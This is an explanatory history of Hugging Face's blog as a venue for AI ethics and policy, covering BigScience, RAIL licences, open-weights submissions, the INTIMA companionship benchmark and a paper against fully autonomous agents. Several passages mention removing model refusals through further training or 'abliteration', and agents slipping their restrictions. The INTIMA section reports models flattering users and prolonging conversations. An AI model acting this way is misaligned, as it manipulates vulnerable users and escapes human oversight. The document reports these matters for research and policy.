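# The Hugging Face Blog as a Venue for AI Ethics and Policy

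## From software tutorials to the first ethics posts, 2020 to mid-2022

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people and organisations publish and download AI models, the datasets used to train them, and demos that anyone can try in a browser. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, a 2023 study, describes the Hub as the most popular repository of pretrained models, which are already trained and ready for others to use or adapt. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper that Hugging Face lists among its own research, covers 851,000 models on the site and 2.2 billion downloads. The company also writes free software for working with such models, most notably the Transformers library.

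Hugging Face started its blog in February 2020 as a place for software tutorials. From about 2021, staff also used it to argue about AI ethics, regulation, and how openly developers should release their models. These posts appear in the same list as the tutorials, and their writers work for the company that hosts many of the models they discuss. This section covers the main blog, whose posts the company keeps in a public code repository. The site later added an editor that lets users publish their own posts.

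### Chatbots and Medium

Hugging Face started out building chatbots. As a side project, Chaumond and Delangue, two of its co-founders, built an early demo that reproduced a conversational model from Google, and they explained it in an article on Medium, a general blogging site. As late as December 2019, Deep Neural Notebooks' *DNN 2* (2019), a podcast episode with the company's chief science officer Thomas Wolf, introduced Hugging Face as a Brooklyn start-up that wanted to build the first "truly social" artificial intelligence. In these years, staff used the company's own Medium publication to explain technical work, such as a system for telling which words in a text refer to the same person.

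Hugging Face also held back some of its models in 2019. That February, OpenAI had announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to write fake news or impersonate others. It released them in steps over nine months. In OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) list Hugging Face among the developers that showed similar caution, because it kept some internal language models private and published information about the limits of chatbots with its latest release. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) adds that Hugging Face described how people could misuse its chatbot and suggested ways to spot misleading chatbots made by others.

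Crootof credits OpenAI's example for this. That may be right, but Crootof also thanks two of the OpenAI report's co-authors for conversations, so the two accounts are not fully independent, and neither gives Hugging Face's own reasons. Hugging Face later argued for open release, but in this earlier case it preferred not to release openly.

### The first ten posts

The main blog opened on 14 February 2020 with Hugging Face's *How to train a new language model from scratch*. The post shows how to build a small model for Esperanto, a constructed language with a very regular grammar. The reader gathers 3 GB of Esperanto text and trains a tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model processes. Because this tokenizer is trained only on Esperanto, it encodes the text in sequences about 30% shorter than GPT-2's tokenizer does. The reader then trains a model with 84 million parameters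 (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict hidden words, and adapts it to label parts of speech.

Only the last step, sharing the model and writing a model card for it, touches on anything like ethics. A model card is a document published alongside a model, and the post suggests that it include "intended uses & limitations". This item is one line in a list that also includes training settings and test results.

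The nine posts that followed were technical too.

| Date | Subject | Account | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Training a language model on Esperanto | julien-c | guide, nlp |
| March 2020 | Methods for generating text | patrickvonplaten | guide, nlp |
| 3 July 2020 | The Reformer, a memory-saving model | patrickvonplaten | research, nlp |
| 10 September 2020 | Sparse matrices for smaller, faster models | madlag | research, nlp |
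| 10 October 2020 | Encoder-decoder models | patrickvonplaten | research, nlp |
| 2 November 2020 | Searching for good training settings with Ray Tune (guest post) | ray-project | open-source-collab, nlp |
| 3 November 2020 | Moving a translation system to Transformers (guest post) | stas | open-source-collab, nlp |
| 9 November 2020 | Building encoder-decoder models from trained parts | patrickvonplaten | guide, nlp |
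| 18 January 2021 | Faster responses for paying customers | Narsil | analysis, nlp |
| 19 January 2021 | Fitting larger models into memory (guest post) | stas | guide |

The tag "nlp" stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. No post in the list is tagged ethics, society or policy. The September post on sparse matrices continues a series that began on Medium, so the blog did not at first change subject when it moved sites.

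The first guest post on the main blog, by Richard Liaw of the software company Anyscale, appeared on 2 November 2020. A guest post by Stas Bekman followed a day later and described moving a translation system into the Transformers library. Both posts showed readers how to use other software with Hugging Face's own.

### From text file to published post

The main blog works like a software project. Hugging Face keeps it on GitHub, a site where programmers store code together with a history of every change, in a repository that holds one file for each of several hundred posts. In the repository's instructions, Hugging Face asks an author to go through these steps:

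1. Create a branch, which is a separate working copy of the repository, and write the post there as a Markdown file (plain text with simple marks for headings and links). The file name becomes the last part of the post's web address.
2. At the top of the file, enter a title, a thumbnail image and the Hugging Face account name of each author. The site turns the account names into a row of pictures at the head of the post.
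3. Add an entry for the post to the blog's index file, `_blog.yml`.
4. Open a pull request, a proposal to copy the changes from the branch into the official version.
5. Merge the pull request. The site then publishes the post automatically.

This arrangement is useful for a blog that discusses policy because it leaves a record. GitHub stores each edit with its date and the account that made it, so if the company revises an argument after publication, readers can check the file's history to see what changed. They can also propose corrections through an "Update on GitHub" button on the post.

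Authorship is also public, but the site shows whichever accounts the writer enters at the top of the file, and an account may belong to an organisation. Liaw's post appears under the account ray-project, and only a line in the text names Liaw as the author.

GitHub allows only accounts with write access to merge a pull request, which in practice leaves the decision to publish a post to staff. The instructions give no criteria for acceptance and mention no editor or review. They seem to be written mainly for colleagues, since they tell the author to merge "your pull request" and the guide to previewing a post is internal to the company's team. An outsider can therefore submit a post on any subject, but has no published standard for predicting whether staff will accept it.

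### BigScience

In January 2021, the month its blog published its ninth and tenth posts, Hugging Face started BigScience with two French public computing bodies as partners. The project aimed to build a large language model in the open, and over 1,000 people from 60 countries took part before it ended in May 2022. They used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to produce BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

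BigScience had a social aim as well as a technical one. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022), written by five Hugging Face staff members, argues that the rising cost of training had concentrated the development of language models in private laboratories that seldom shared the details. The people the models would affect had no say in the design, and regulators could respond only after harm had occurred. The project was an attempt to bring in legal, ethical and social expertise while the participants were still choosing the data and the terms of release.

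It did this through 30 working groups, each with its own focus. Jernite and colleagues sort the social side of the work into the running of the project, the data, and the release of the model. For each of these the participants asked which people their choices would affect, which values should guide them, what the law already required, and how to organise the work accordingly. The answers took the form of documents and tools:

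- For the project as a whole, the participants wrote an ethical charter and a legal playbook, which covered several jurisdictions and was meant for researchers who handle data about people.
- For the data, they drafted an agreement between those who own texts and those who host them. Language experts catalogued sources from different parts of the world, and native speakers helped to develop the tools for cleaning the text.
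- For the release, they wrote a detailed model card and a RAIL licence, which lets people use and share the model but forbids a list of harmful uses.

Jernite and colleagues treat ethics as voluntary and law as backed by sanctions, and they use "governance" for the rules that put both into practice. BigScience wanted the charter to commit contributors to shared values and to serve as the basis for later documents on particular ethical and legal questions. According to a companion article on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site, the project aimed for consensus when making decisions because this seemed to fit the charter best.

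The licence is the clearest case of an ethical judgement that reached the finished product, since anyone who uses BLOOM has to accept its restrictions. It is harder to tell how much the ethicists and lawyers changed the model itself. Jernite and colleagues, who helped to run the project, list what it produced but say little about which technical choices would have been different without that input. They claim only "meaningful progress" on questions too large for the time available.

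They also published the account in June 2022 on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, and BigScience had its own blog. Hugging Face's staff thus published their fullest writing on ethics in this period outside the Hugging Face blog.

### The first ethics posts

The main blog's posts were closer to the tutorials. One of its earliest posts with an ethical argument, Hugging Face's *Introducing the 🤗 Data Measurements Tool* (2021), came out on 29 November 2021, a year after the first guest post. It announces a program that lets people inspect a dataset without writing code. According to Hugging Face's *Commit History*, the staff who worked on the program included Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Yacine Jernite, who all also signed the BigScience article. Mitchell had earlier founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to TWIML AI's *Margaret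 Mitchell*.

The argument, made in three paragraphs near the top, presents the tool as a remedy for two problems. Developers routinely scrape training data from websites and pay little attention to what it contains or how it will shape a model. Researchers also agree that people from many disciplines should have a say in building datasets, but looking inside one usually takes programming skill, which shuts most of them out.

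The rest of the post is a manual. Some of the measurements are simple, such as the number of missing entries and duplicates and the spread of text lengths. Another tests whether the words follow Zipf's law, the observation that in ordinary language a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the word's rank and α is close to 1. An α above 2 suggests that the dataset contains something other than natural language, such as leftover web code.

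The measurement with the most direct bearing on ethics looks for stereotypes. It uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

nPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−log p(x, y))

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding both words together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each one. The result is 0 if the words are unrelated and 1 if they only occur together. A high score between a word for a group of people and an insulting or stereotyped word suggests a problem with the data. The first version covered terms for gender and sexual orientation in only a handful of English datasets. It could show developers that an association existed, but they had to decide what to do about it. A year later, *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) made the general case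 for such measurements, comparing them to an object's height, width and volume.

The next post, Hugging Face's *CO2 Emissions and the 🤗 Hub* (2022), published on 22 April, leans further towards software. It argues in a few sentences that climate change is a serious problem, that computing uses energy, and that reporting emissions would make the field more transparent, then moves on to code. One example searches the Hub for models whose training emitted no more than 100 grams of carbon dioxide, which returned 191 models. A search for those above 500 grams returned 10, including a small Danish model at about 4 kilograms. Another example records emissions automatically during training so that the developer can copy the figure into the model card.

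These searches can find only models whose makers reported a figure, so they reveal little about the Hub as a whole, but they gave developers a reason to report. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* points out that a filter for reported emissions in effect rewards models that report them by making those models more visible. The company was using the design of its site to encourage reporting, which the post itself barely argues for.

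Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, published on 19 May 2022, broke with this pattern. It is an ethical charter rather than a tool announcement, and it covers a project by the company's multimodal group, whose models combine different kinds of data, such as text and images. Like the BigScience participants, the group wrote down its principles for the project as a whole. The group names uses it wants to prevent, including harassment, the generation of personal information, and careless use in medicine, law, finance or immigration. It also commits to being transparent, fair and self-critical, to sharing reproducible work and to giving credit.

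The group acknowledges in the charter that its values can conflict, as when sharing a dataset would expose the people in it. It offers no rule for such cases beyond weighing risks and benefits one case at a time, and it names no one who could hold it to its promises. It does commit to making any changes in the post itself, explaining them, and tracking them through GitHub. This made a routine from software development part of an ethical commitment, since readers could check whether the group had quietly dropped a principle.

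BigScience ended the same month. Some of the Hugging Face staff involved wanted to keep a place for this kind of research, and in June 2022 they formed the Machine Learning and Society team. Three years later, Hugging Face (2025) said they chose to do this inside the company because the Hub let the team see how very different communities build and use AI. The team takes its research questions from that activity, which keeps its work close to what developers do but also means that it studies its employer's platform.

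Giada Pistilli, a philosopher, worked at Hugging Face as an ethicist and, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*, coordinated the drafting of an ethical charter. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer, advised on technology and regulation at the company. The Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?* describes him as a specialist in open source and intellectual property. Hugging Face now had people whose job was to write about ethics and law, and they soon had a regular slot on the main blog, starting with *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1*.

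## The ethics newsletter and the policy submissions, 2022 to 2024

The newsletter's first issue came out on 22 September 2022, signed by "Meg" (Margaret Mitchell) on behalf of the Ethics and Society regulars. Hugging Face describes the regulars as an open group of people from across the company, so the newsletter drew on a wider group than the Machine Learning and Society team, then three months old. The regulars planned an issue for every solstice and equinox. They kept to this schedule for a year, publishing in December 2022 and in March, June and September 2023, but the sixth issue did not appear until June 2024.

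### Bias, lawmakers and data

Mitchell's main claim in issue 1 was that a company can make decisions informed by values only if everyone who works there shares responsibility for them, so the regulars chose not to be a dedicated team. They also declined to publish a general list of values and instead promised to explain their thinking project by project, as the multimodal group had done in its charter that May. This approach suits a company with very different projects, but outsiders have no fixed standard to hold the company to.

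Issue 2 dealt with bias in machine learning. Its main point was that developers can tackle bias at any stage, from choosing who takes part and defining the task to collecting data and training the model. In a later submission to the US government, Hugging Face cited Issue 2 to support the view that a model's risks depend on decisions made throughout its development.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4*, published on 26 June 2023, argues that researchers need better ways to evaluate bias in text-to-image models. Users were uploading thousands of these models to the Hub, and no standard test for their biases existed. Bias can come from the training images or from attempts to clean them up. OpenAI found that filtering DALL-E 2's training data could make biases worse. Bias can also come from CLIP, a separate model that helps many image generators interpret requests and tends to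 treat white, middle-aged men as the default.

How much a stereotyped picture matters depends on its use. A graphic designer who gets one can change the request and try again, but a police artist who uses the same model to sketch a suspect may reinforce a racial stereotype in a criminal case. The regulars also asked, without answering, whose values a developer should follow when trying to build a model that shows society as it ought to be.

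Issue 5, *Hugging Face Goes To Washington and Other Summer 2023 Musings*, covered the company's dealings with lawmakers. According to Hugging Face, its chief executive, Delangue, had testified to a House of Representatives committee that June and made a statement to a Senate forum on AI in September.

Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee wrote Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6*, published on 24 June 2024. They argue that good data is data that fits its purpose. A model that predicts heart disease needs patients' histories and exact medication doses, but it usually doesn't need their phone numbers, and leaving these out protects privacy. As an example of the company's own practices, they describe OBELICS, a dataset of text and images whose creators removed images that people had opted out of AI training and let no image appear more than ten times.

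The newsletter's bylines are less consistent than those of a research paper. An article list on Hugging Face shows ten accounts beside issue 6, while the issue's suggested citation names only Ghosh and Kaffee. Five people signed issue 3, but its citation names nine, in descending order of contribution.

### "Ethical openness"

The first of those nine is Irene Solaiman, previously the lead author of OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* sets out the company's case for letting people share models openly while keeping some control over what they share.

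The argument is that if only a few companies can build and inspect AI systems, those companies decide what the systems do and whose needs they serve. Open development lets many more people work on the technology, adapt it and look for harms. On this view, openness is partly a safety measure, because harms often fall on minority groups and vary with the setting, and people from many backgrounds have a better chance of noticing them.

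The regulars admit that openness means "less risk control", a trade-off Solaiman (2023) had described shortly before in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. They add that the problem grows as models become able to produce more kinds of content, and that Hugging Face may amplify the harm by hosting them.

Their answer is to reject an "all-or-nothing" choice between releasing a model and withholding it. When deciding what to do about a particular model or dataset, they look at three things:

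- its origin
- how its developers handle it
- how people have used it

The regulars do not define these tests further or say how to weigh them against each other. A later case partly illustrates the first test. Hugging Face reported in 2024 that it had limited the use of GPT-4chan because its developer had trained it in a way that led it to produce a disproportionate amount of harassing text. The company had also acted against models trained to copy someone's voice or likeness without consent.

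Issue 3 lists what the company was doing in support of this approach:

- **Flagging.** Any logged-in user can report a model, dataset, demo or discussion. The report opens a conversation on the item's own page, where its owner can reply.
- **Moderation of discussions.** Staff check that users follow the site's code of conduct.
- **Model cards.** Staff document the most-downloaded models, covering social impacts, biases and the uses for which each model is or is not suitable.
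- **Audience tags.** A "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material, which the visitor can click through.
- **RAIL licences.** The company encourages developers to use them.
- **Research.** Staff study which models and datasets people have misused or are most likely to misuse.

If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible in feeds and lists of trending models, asking the owner to gate it (so that people need permission to download it) or make it private, or disabling access. In a draft, Hugging Face would have gated such models itself. The published version leaves that step to the owner, which fits the emphasis on shared responsibility but weakens the measure when the owner is the problem.

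### RAIL licences

Hugging Face's main example of a RAIL licence was the one for BLOOM, the BigScience model released on 12 July 2022. Muñoz Ferrandis, the company's lawyer, told Analytics India Magazine that BigScience could not use an open source licence because of what people might do with the model. Open source licences, by the usual definition, may not forbid particular uses. The drafters therefore wrote a new licence based on the values in the BigScience charter. Muñoz Ferrandis presented this type of licence on the main blog on 31 August 2022.

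The "open" in OpenRAIL means that people can get the model free of charge and share it, modified or not. The idea spread quickly. In *Position*, a paper with Hugging Face co-authors, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues count on the order of 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023.

Adopting a RAIL licence does not ensure that anyone will enforce it. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor warn in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that the restrictions alone may not prevent misuse and that the licensor has to decide whether to act. Solaiman explains that enforcement is difficult because a licensor cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, and going to court takes time and money. A RAIL licence may therefore deter a business that fears being sued, but it offers little protection against an anonymous user who never meant to obey it.

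### How a policy post works

The newsletter set out the company's general views, and another series on the main blog, usually titled "AI Policy @🤗", reported how the company presented them to governments. Most of these posts stem from a request for information, a government's public call for written comments before it makes policy. Staff write a response, file it with the agency, and then publish a short summary on the blog with a link to the full text, so readers can check the summary against it.

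Hugging Face says this work draws on researchers and developers, including the Ethics and Society regulars, the legal team and engineers who work on subjects such as healthcare and evaluation. It says the work is not part of a "vertical communications or global affairs organization". The submissions do read like the work of researchers. The 2024 response on open weights has 156 footnotes, many to academic papers and some to the company's own blog posts. But Hugging Face also had a head of global policy, Solaiman, and a company's researchers can share its commercial interests as much as its press officers do.

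The first response in the series, from late June 2022, shows these interests plainly. The US government was planning a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data. *AI Policy @🤗: Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* asks for standard documentation, tools for people who cannot program, checks for misuse, resources in several languages, and expert advisers on ethics. It suggests Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, as an adviser, and offers the company's product AutoTrain and the BigScience project as examples to follow. The advice may be sound, but following it would also have made the company's staff and tools more influential.

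A year later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. Hugging Face filed its answer on 12 June 2023 and summarised it in an *AI Policy @🤗* post. The company argued that checks should cover every stage of development, because checking only at the end encourages developers to fix visible problems and leave deeper ones. It said developers should keep good internal records and give outsiders enough access to verify them. It also wanted journalists, advocacy groups and affected people to take part alongside engineers.

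In Europe, Hugging Face worked with allies. The European Parliament had added rules for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, to its version of the EU's AI Act. On 26 July 2023 the company published a joint position paper with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. As summarised in Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, the partners wanted lawmakers to:

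- define AI components clearly
- confirm that developers do not fall under the Act merely by working together on open source components and placing them in public repositories
- have the new AI Office work with open source developers
- allow limited testing in real conditions for research
- set requirements for foundation models in proportion to how developers build and release them

The second request mattered most to Hugging Face and GitHub, whose businesses depend on people sharing work in public repositories. According to VentureBeat, the coalition worried more broadly that "overbroad obligations" would favour companies with closed models.

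Hugging Face lists two submissions to the US executive branch in 2022, three in 2023 and five in 2024. The 2024 submissions include its March response to NTIA on open weights.

By the end of that year the AI Act was law, and Hugging Face began explaining it to the people who had to follow it. On 2 December, Bruna Trevelin, Kaffee and Yacine Jernite published the company's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024). They explain that the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as large language models. The strictest of those rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. By one estimate, only eight models had passed that mark by August 2024.

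Most developers on the Hub work below the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. According to the guide, the main duties of those who release a general-purpose model under an open source licence are to publish a summary of the training content and to have a policy for following EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs from AI training. Developers who build a chatbot or image generator must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and mark generated content in a form that software can detect.

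The guide refers readers to Hugging Face's own tools for several of these tasks, so it also promotes the Hub. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* nevertheless builds on the guide and calls it helpful.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to the company's position is that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that developers can no longer withdraw the weights or see how people use them. It adds that users can strip out a model's safeguards with further training, which takes far less money and skill than building a new model, and then pass on the altered version. The objection weakens every remedy in issue 3, since hiding, gating or deleting a model on the Hub does not affect copies that users have already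 downloaded.

Solaiman's 2023 paper, which Hugging Face funded, accepts much of this. It replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of release.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or see a few selected results | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's site or app | Midjourney |
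| Cloud or API | Connect their own programs to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model, without necessarily having its training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download every component | BLOOM |

The more open releases further down the table let outsiders audit a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over risk. Solaiman says that downloadable models make it easier to disable safety controls. Gating access is also unreliable because an approved user can pass the files to someone else.

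The counterargument is that tighter control concentrates power in large companies, and people can still attack a model when they can only send it questions. Staged release can also fail. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service. Solaiman therefore recommends combining several safeguards at any level of release. Solaiman does not specify which level suits a given model, and notes that no clear standard exists for when a system is safe to release widely.

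Hugging Face's March 2024 response defends open weights more strongly. On recalling models, it argues that a hosting site can warn users, steer them to safer models, restrict downloads or remove a model, and so "drastically" reduce its availability. A company can switch off a closed model completely, but may hesitate if a popular product depends on it. Hugging Face concedes that a hosting site has no control over files that people share directly, for example by torrent.

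The company points out that users often get around the safeguards of closed models as well. It would rather have developers build safety in from the start. The makers of StarCoder 2, a model for writing code, removed known malware from the training data to make the model harder to adapt for attacks.

The response also lists three conditions that must all hold for open weights to be more dangerous than access through an API. The misuse must require further training that the API does not allow, software must be able to recognise the harmful output easily, and the API's safeguards must withstand simple tricks. The last two conditions are central to the disagreement because they depend on how well closed developers can detect and block misuse. If those developers improve, the extra risk from open weights grows, even if the open models stay the same.

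The reply is strongest for harms that depend on easy access. Far fewer people will make abusive images if they cannot find a suitable model on a popular site. The reply is much weaker for rare but catastrophic harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, because one determined group with one copy of the model could be enough.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. It agreed with the critics that nobody can feasibly reverse a release and that the protections available for closed models do not work reliably on open ones, but it advised the government not to restrict the open models then available. It said any restriction would have to be based on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of closed models, other technologies and existing open models. It found that the evidence did not show that such restrictions were justified, or that they never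 would be.

NTIA therefore told the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and stay ready to limit some releases later. This was close to the outcome Hugging Face wanted, but NTIA reached it because there was little evidence. It did not endorse the idea that hosting sites could contain the risk, and it warned that proof of danger might come only after someone had released a dangerous model.

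In 2025 federal policy moved from monitoring open weights to promoting them. In January, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for NTIA's report. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, left developers to decide whether to release weights and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

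## Community articles, personal bylines and research papers, 2024 to 2026

In the Hugging Face blog's first years, people who wanted to post needed someone with access to the company's GitHub repository to merge their text. By mid-2024 the company was testing an editor on the Hub that let people publish under their own accounts. Members of the Machine Learning and Society team came to publish most of their essays this way, often alongside a research paper on the same subject.

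### Who may publish

Hugging Face began community articles with a trial in which users asked to join Blog Explorers, an organisation on the Hub, and could publish once the company had let them in. On its *Blog Explorers* page in July 2024, Hugging Face asked for long, technical posts on machine learning, told writers to avoid advertising paid products, and warned that it would hide "low quality and non-technical" posts from the blog's main page. It later also asked for original work and said it would hide posts written by language models. Neither version of the page makes an exception for staff, so on a literal reading an essay about consent or EU law did not belong on the main page even if an employee wrote it.

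Hugging Face gradually replaced the waiting list with paid access. On 20 January 2025, it announced in *Yay! Organizations can now publish blog Articles* (2025) that organisations could publish under their own names if they subscribed to its Enterprise Hub plan. Individuals could still ask to join the trial that November. On 8 December, according to its *Changelog* (2025), the company began to feature articles from organisations with a Team or Enterprise plan and at least 30 seats in the blog's main section. By April 2026, its *Subscribe to Pro* page listed publishing articles among the benefits of a $9-a-month plan.

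According to Hugging Face's *Blog Articles* documentation of July 2026, publishing under a personal account requires a Pro plan or write access in an organisation that pays for a Team or Enterprise plan. A large customer can therefore get its product news into the main section, while an independent critic has to pay to publish at all, with no promise of prominence.

Around 2 June 2026, in a commit labelled *docs*, Hugging Face also added guidelines on subject matter. An article should either explore a concept in AI science or engineering, or announce the release of something open source, such as a model, dataset or tool. A policy essay fits neither category, although one of the company's examples of a suitable article, "Uncensor any LLM with abliteration", raises ethical questions by showing readers how to remove a model's refusals. The company mentions no penalty for articles outside the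 two categories.

### What the team's catalogue shows

The team keeps a catalogue of its papers, posts, datasets and demos. A copy from January 2026 lists 31 items from 2025 as blog posts. Three have main-blog addresses, 27 are under personal accounts, and one is under the account of a competition, the Frugal AI Challenge. Ten of the personal posts are under Pistilli's account, mostly about consent and people who confide in chatbots. Eight are under Luccioni's, all about energy and the environment.

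The three posts on the main blog are a newsletter issue, the company's response to the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, and a post about a tool for cloning voices with consent. The main blog thus carried formal statements and software, while most of the essays were published elsewhere.

The catalogue's coverage of earlier years is too patchy for the count to prove that the team moved its essays off the main blog. It includes no blog posts from before 2024, when the newsletter was the team's main outlet. It has only three from 2024, all under personal accounts, and leaves out newsletter issue 6, which ran on the main blog. A list of articles linked to Kaffee's account, on another copy of Hugging Face's site, has five more from that year: the guide to the EU AI Act and posts on Wikipedia data, user reports, auditing and public policy. When the team announced its website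 in October 2025, Hugging Face said only that the site gathered "much of" the team's work.

### Who speaks for the company

A personal byline makes it harder to tell whether a post gives the company's view. The author can publish without a colleague merging the text, and only the author and any listed co-authors can edit it. Hugging Face's instructions for these articles don't mention a public record of changes like the one GitHub keeps for the main blog.

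Some posts under employees' personal accounts are official company statements. On 2 June 2025, the company's response to a US plan for AI research appeared under Ghosh's account with the usual "AI Policy @🤗" title, although its response to the White House had appeared on the main blog in March. Hugging Face also lists two posts about the EU's Code of Practice, one under Jernite's account and one under Kaffee's, among its policy submissions. The team's post about its first three years, written as "we", is also labelled "Community Article".

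A post's address therefore shows whose account it belongs to, but not who approved it. To find out whether the company stands behind an argument, readers have to check whether it appears in the list of submissions. The arguments in most of the essays on consent, companionship and energy do not appear there.

### Papers that became posts, and posts that became papers

The team often published the same work as both a post and a paper. The paper on CIVICS, a dataset for studying the values that language models express, came out on 13 May 2024, and Pistilli's post followed on 19 June.

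For *CIVICS* (2024), Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues collected 699 statements from governments, civil rights groups and news agencies in nine national settings. The statements covered immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Earlier studies had often relied on machine translations of English surveys, so the researchers chose statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish, which they spoke at a native or near-native level.

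CIVICS tested open-weight models by calculating how likely each was to agree with a statement and by collecting longer answers. Models refused more often when a statement was in English or translated, and they differed most on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare. The five people who labelled the statements were all White and lived in the US, the UK or the EU, a narrow group for a dataset about cultural variety. A year later, Pistilli returned to CIVICS in another post and argued that developers should build AI with the communities it affects.

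Pistilli published three posts on consent between February and April 2025, the first drawing on the history of medical ethics. The paper *Can AI be Consentful?* came out on 1 July, and a post with almost the same title on 8 July. The paper's main point is that people cannot meaningfully consent to uses of their data that nobody can predict. The post has more on remedies, such as permissions that people can adjust over time and collective control of data.

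In October, a post on the main blog presented software that implements part of this. The software's "voice consent gate" lets a model clone a voice only after the speaker has said a consent phrase aloud and the program has recognised it.

With the companionship benchmark INTIMA, the post came first. On 21 July 2025 Pistilli argued that AI assistants might encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that researchers needed better ways to measure this. The team released the dataset on 4 August and the paper on 9 August. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built and ran the test as follows:

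1. They found 698 posts containing the word "companion" on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and selected 53 that gave detailed personal accounts. From these they drew up a list of 32 behaviours, such as giving the chatbot a name, using it in place of therapy, or preferring it to people.
2. Three open-weight models wrote four prompts each for 31 of the behaviours. After removing four poor prompts, the researchers had 31 × 4 × 3 − 4 = 368.
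3. They gave each prompt once to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet.
4. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each answer low, medium or high on a set of traits. Four traits encourage companionship: excessive agreement, humanlike language, attempts to prolong the conversation, and suggestions that the AI is better than human company. Another four set boundaries, for instance by sending the user to other people or refusing to play a human role.

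All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. They rarely suggested they were better than human company. They explained their technical limits when users said the AI was "growing", so they could set boundaries in some situations.

The commercial models were weak in different situations. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude-4-Sonnet was the most likely to resist a human role and to encourage contact with other people. When users described loneliness, grief or mental illness, it set boundaries as rarely as Gemma-3 did, while o3-mini set them more often.

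Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable. Their results support this better for Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemma-3 than for the other two models. The test also used one judge and one answer per message, and it tested only single messages, although emotional attachment usually builds over many conversations.

*Beyond Small Talk*, an October 2026 study of how people confide in chatbots, kept INTIMA's measures but used three judges and took the most common rating. The three judges all gave different ratings in about 1.57% of cases. This figure excludes two-to-one splits, so it doesn't show how often a single judge would have differed from the majority.

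### Against fully autonomous agents

Hugging Face published *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) as newsletter issue 7 on 13 January 2025. It covers AI agents, systems that split a goal into steps and carry them out with little human input, and recommends that nobody develop fully autonomous ones. In February, the paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) made the same central claim. Both use a five-level scale adapted from a post about smolagents, Hugging Face's own software for building agents.

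| Level | What the model decides | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | What each path does |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Which functions exist and when they run |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
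| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | At most, the broad functions |

The argument is that each step up the scale gives up some human control. Actions that are safe individually can combine into something harmful, and developers can block only what they foresee. An agent that writes and runs its own code without constraints could get around any restriction placed on it. One failure can also lead to others. If an attacker takes over an agent with access to someone's email, a safety problem becomes a privacy problem, and users who trust the agent are less likely to notice. Hugging Face thinks the benefits of semi-autonomous agents may outweigh their risks.

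The post lists possible benefits and risks under 16 values, including privacy, equity and truthfulness. Mitchell and colleagues reduce these to 14 values and also assess how the benefits and risks under each change as autonomy increases. For example, the risks to privacy, safety and security grow, while for efficiency both the benefits and the risks grow.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm as a warning. In 1980, US computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews went to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the mistake. Some researchers favor full autonomy because they think it would help explain human intelligence, or because they see it as part of artificial general intelligence, which they expect to bring large benefits. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system.

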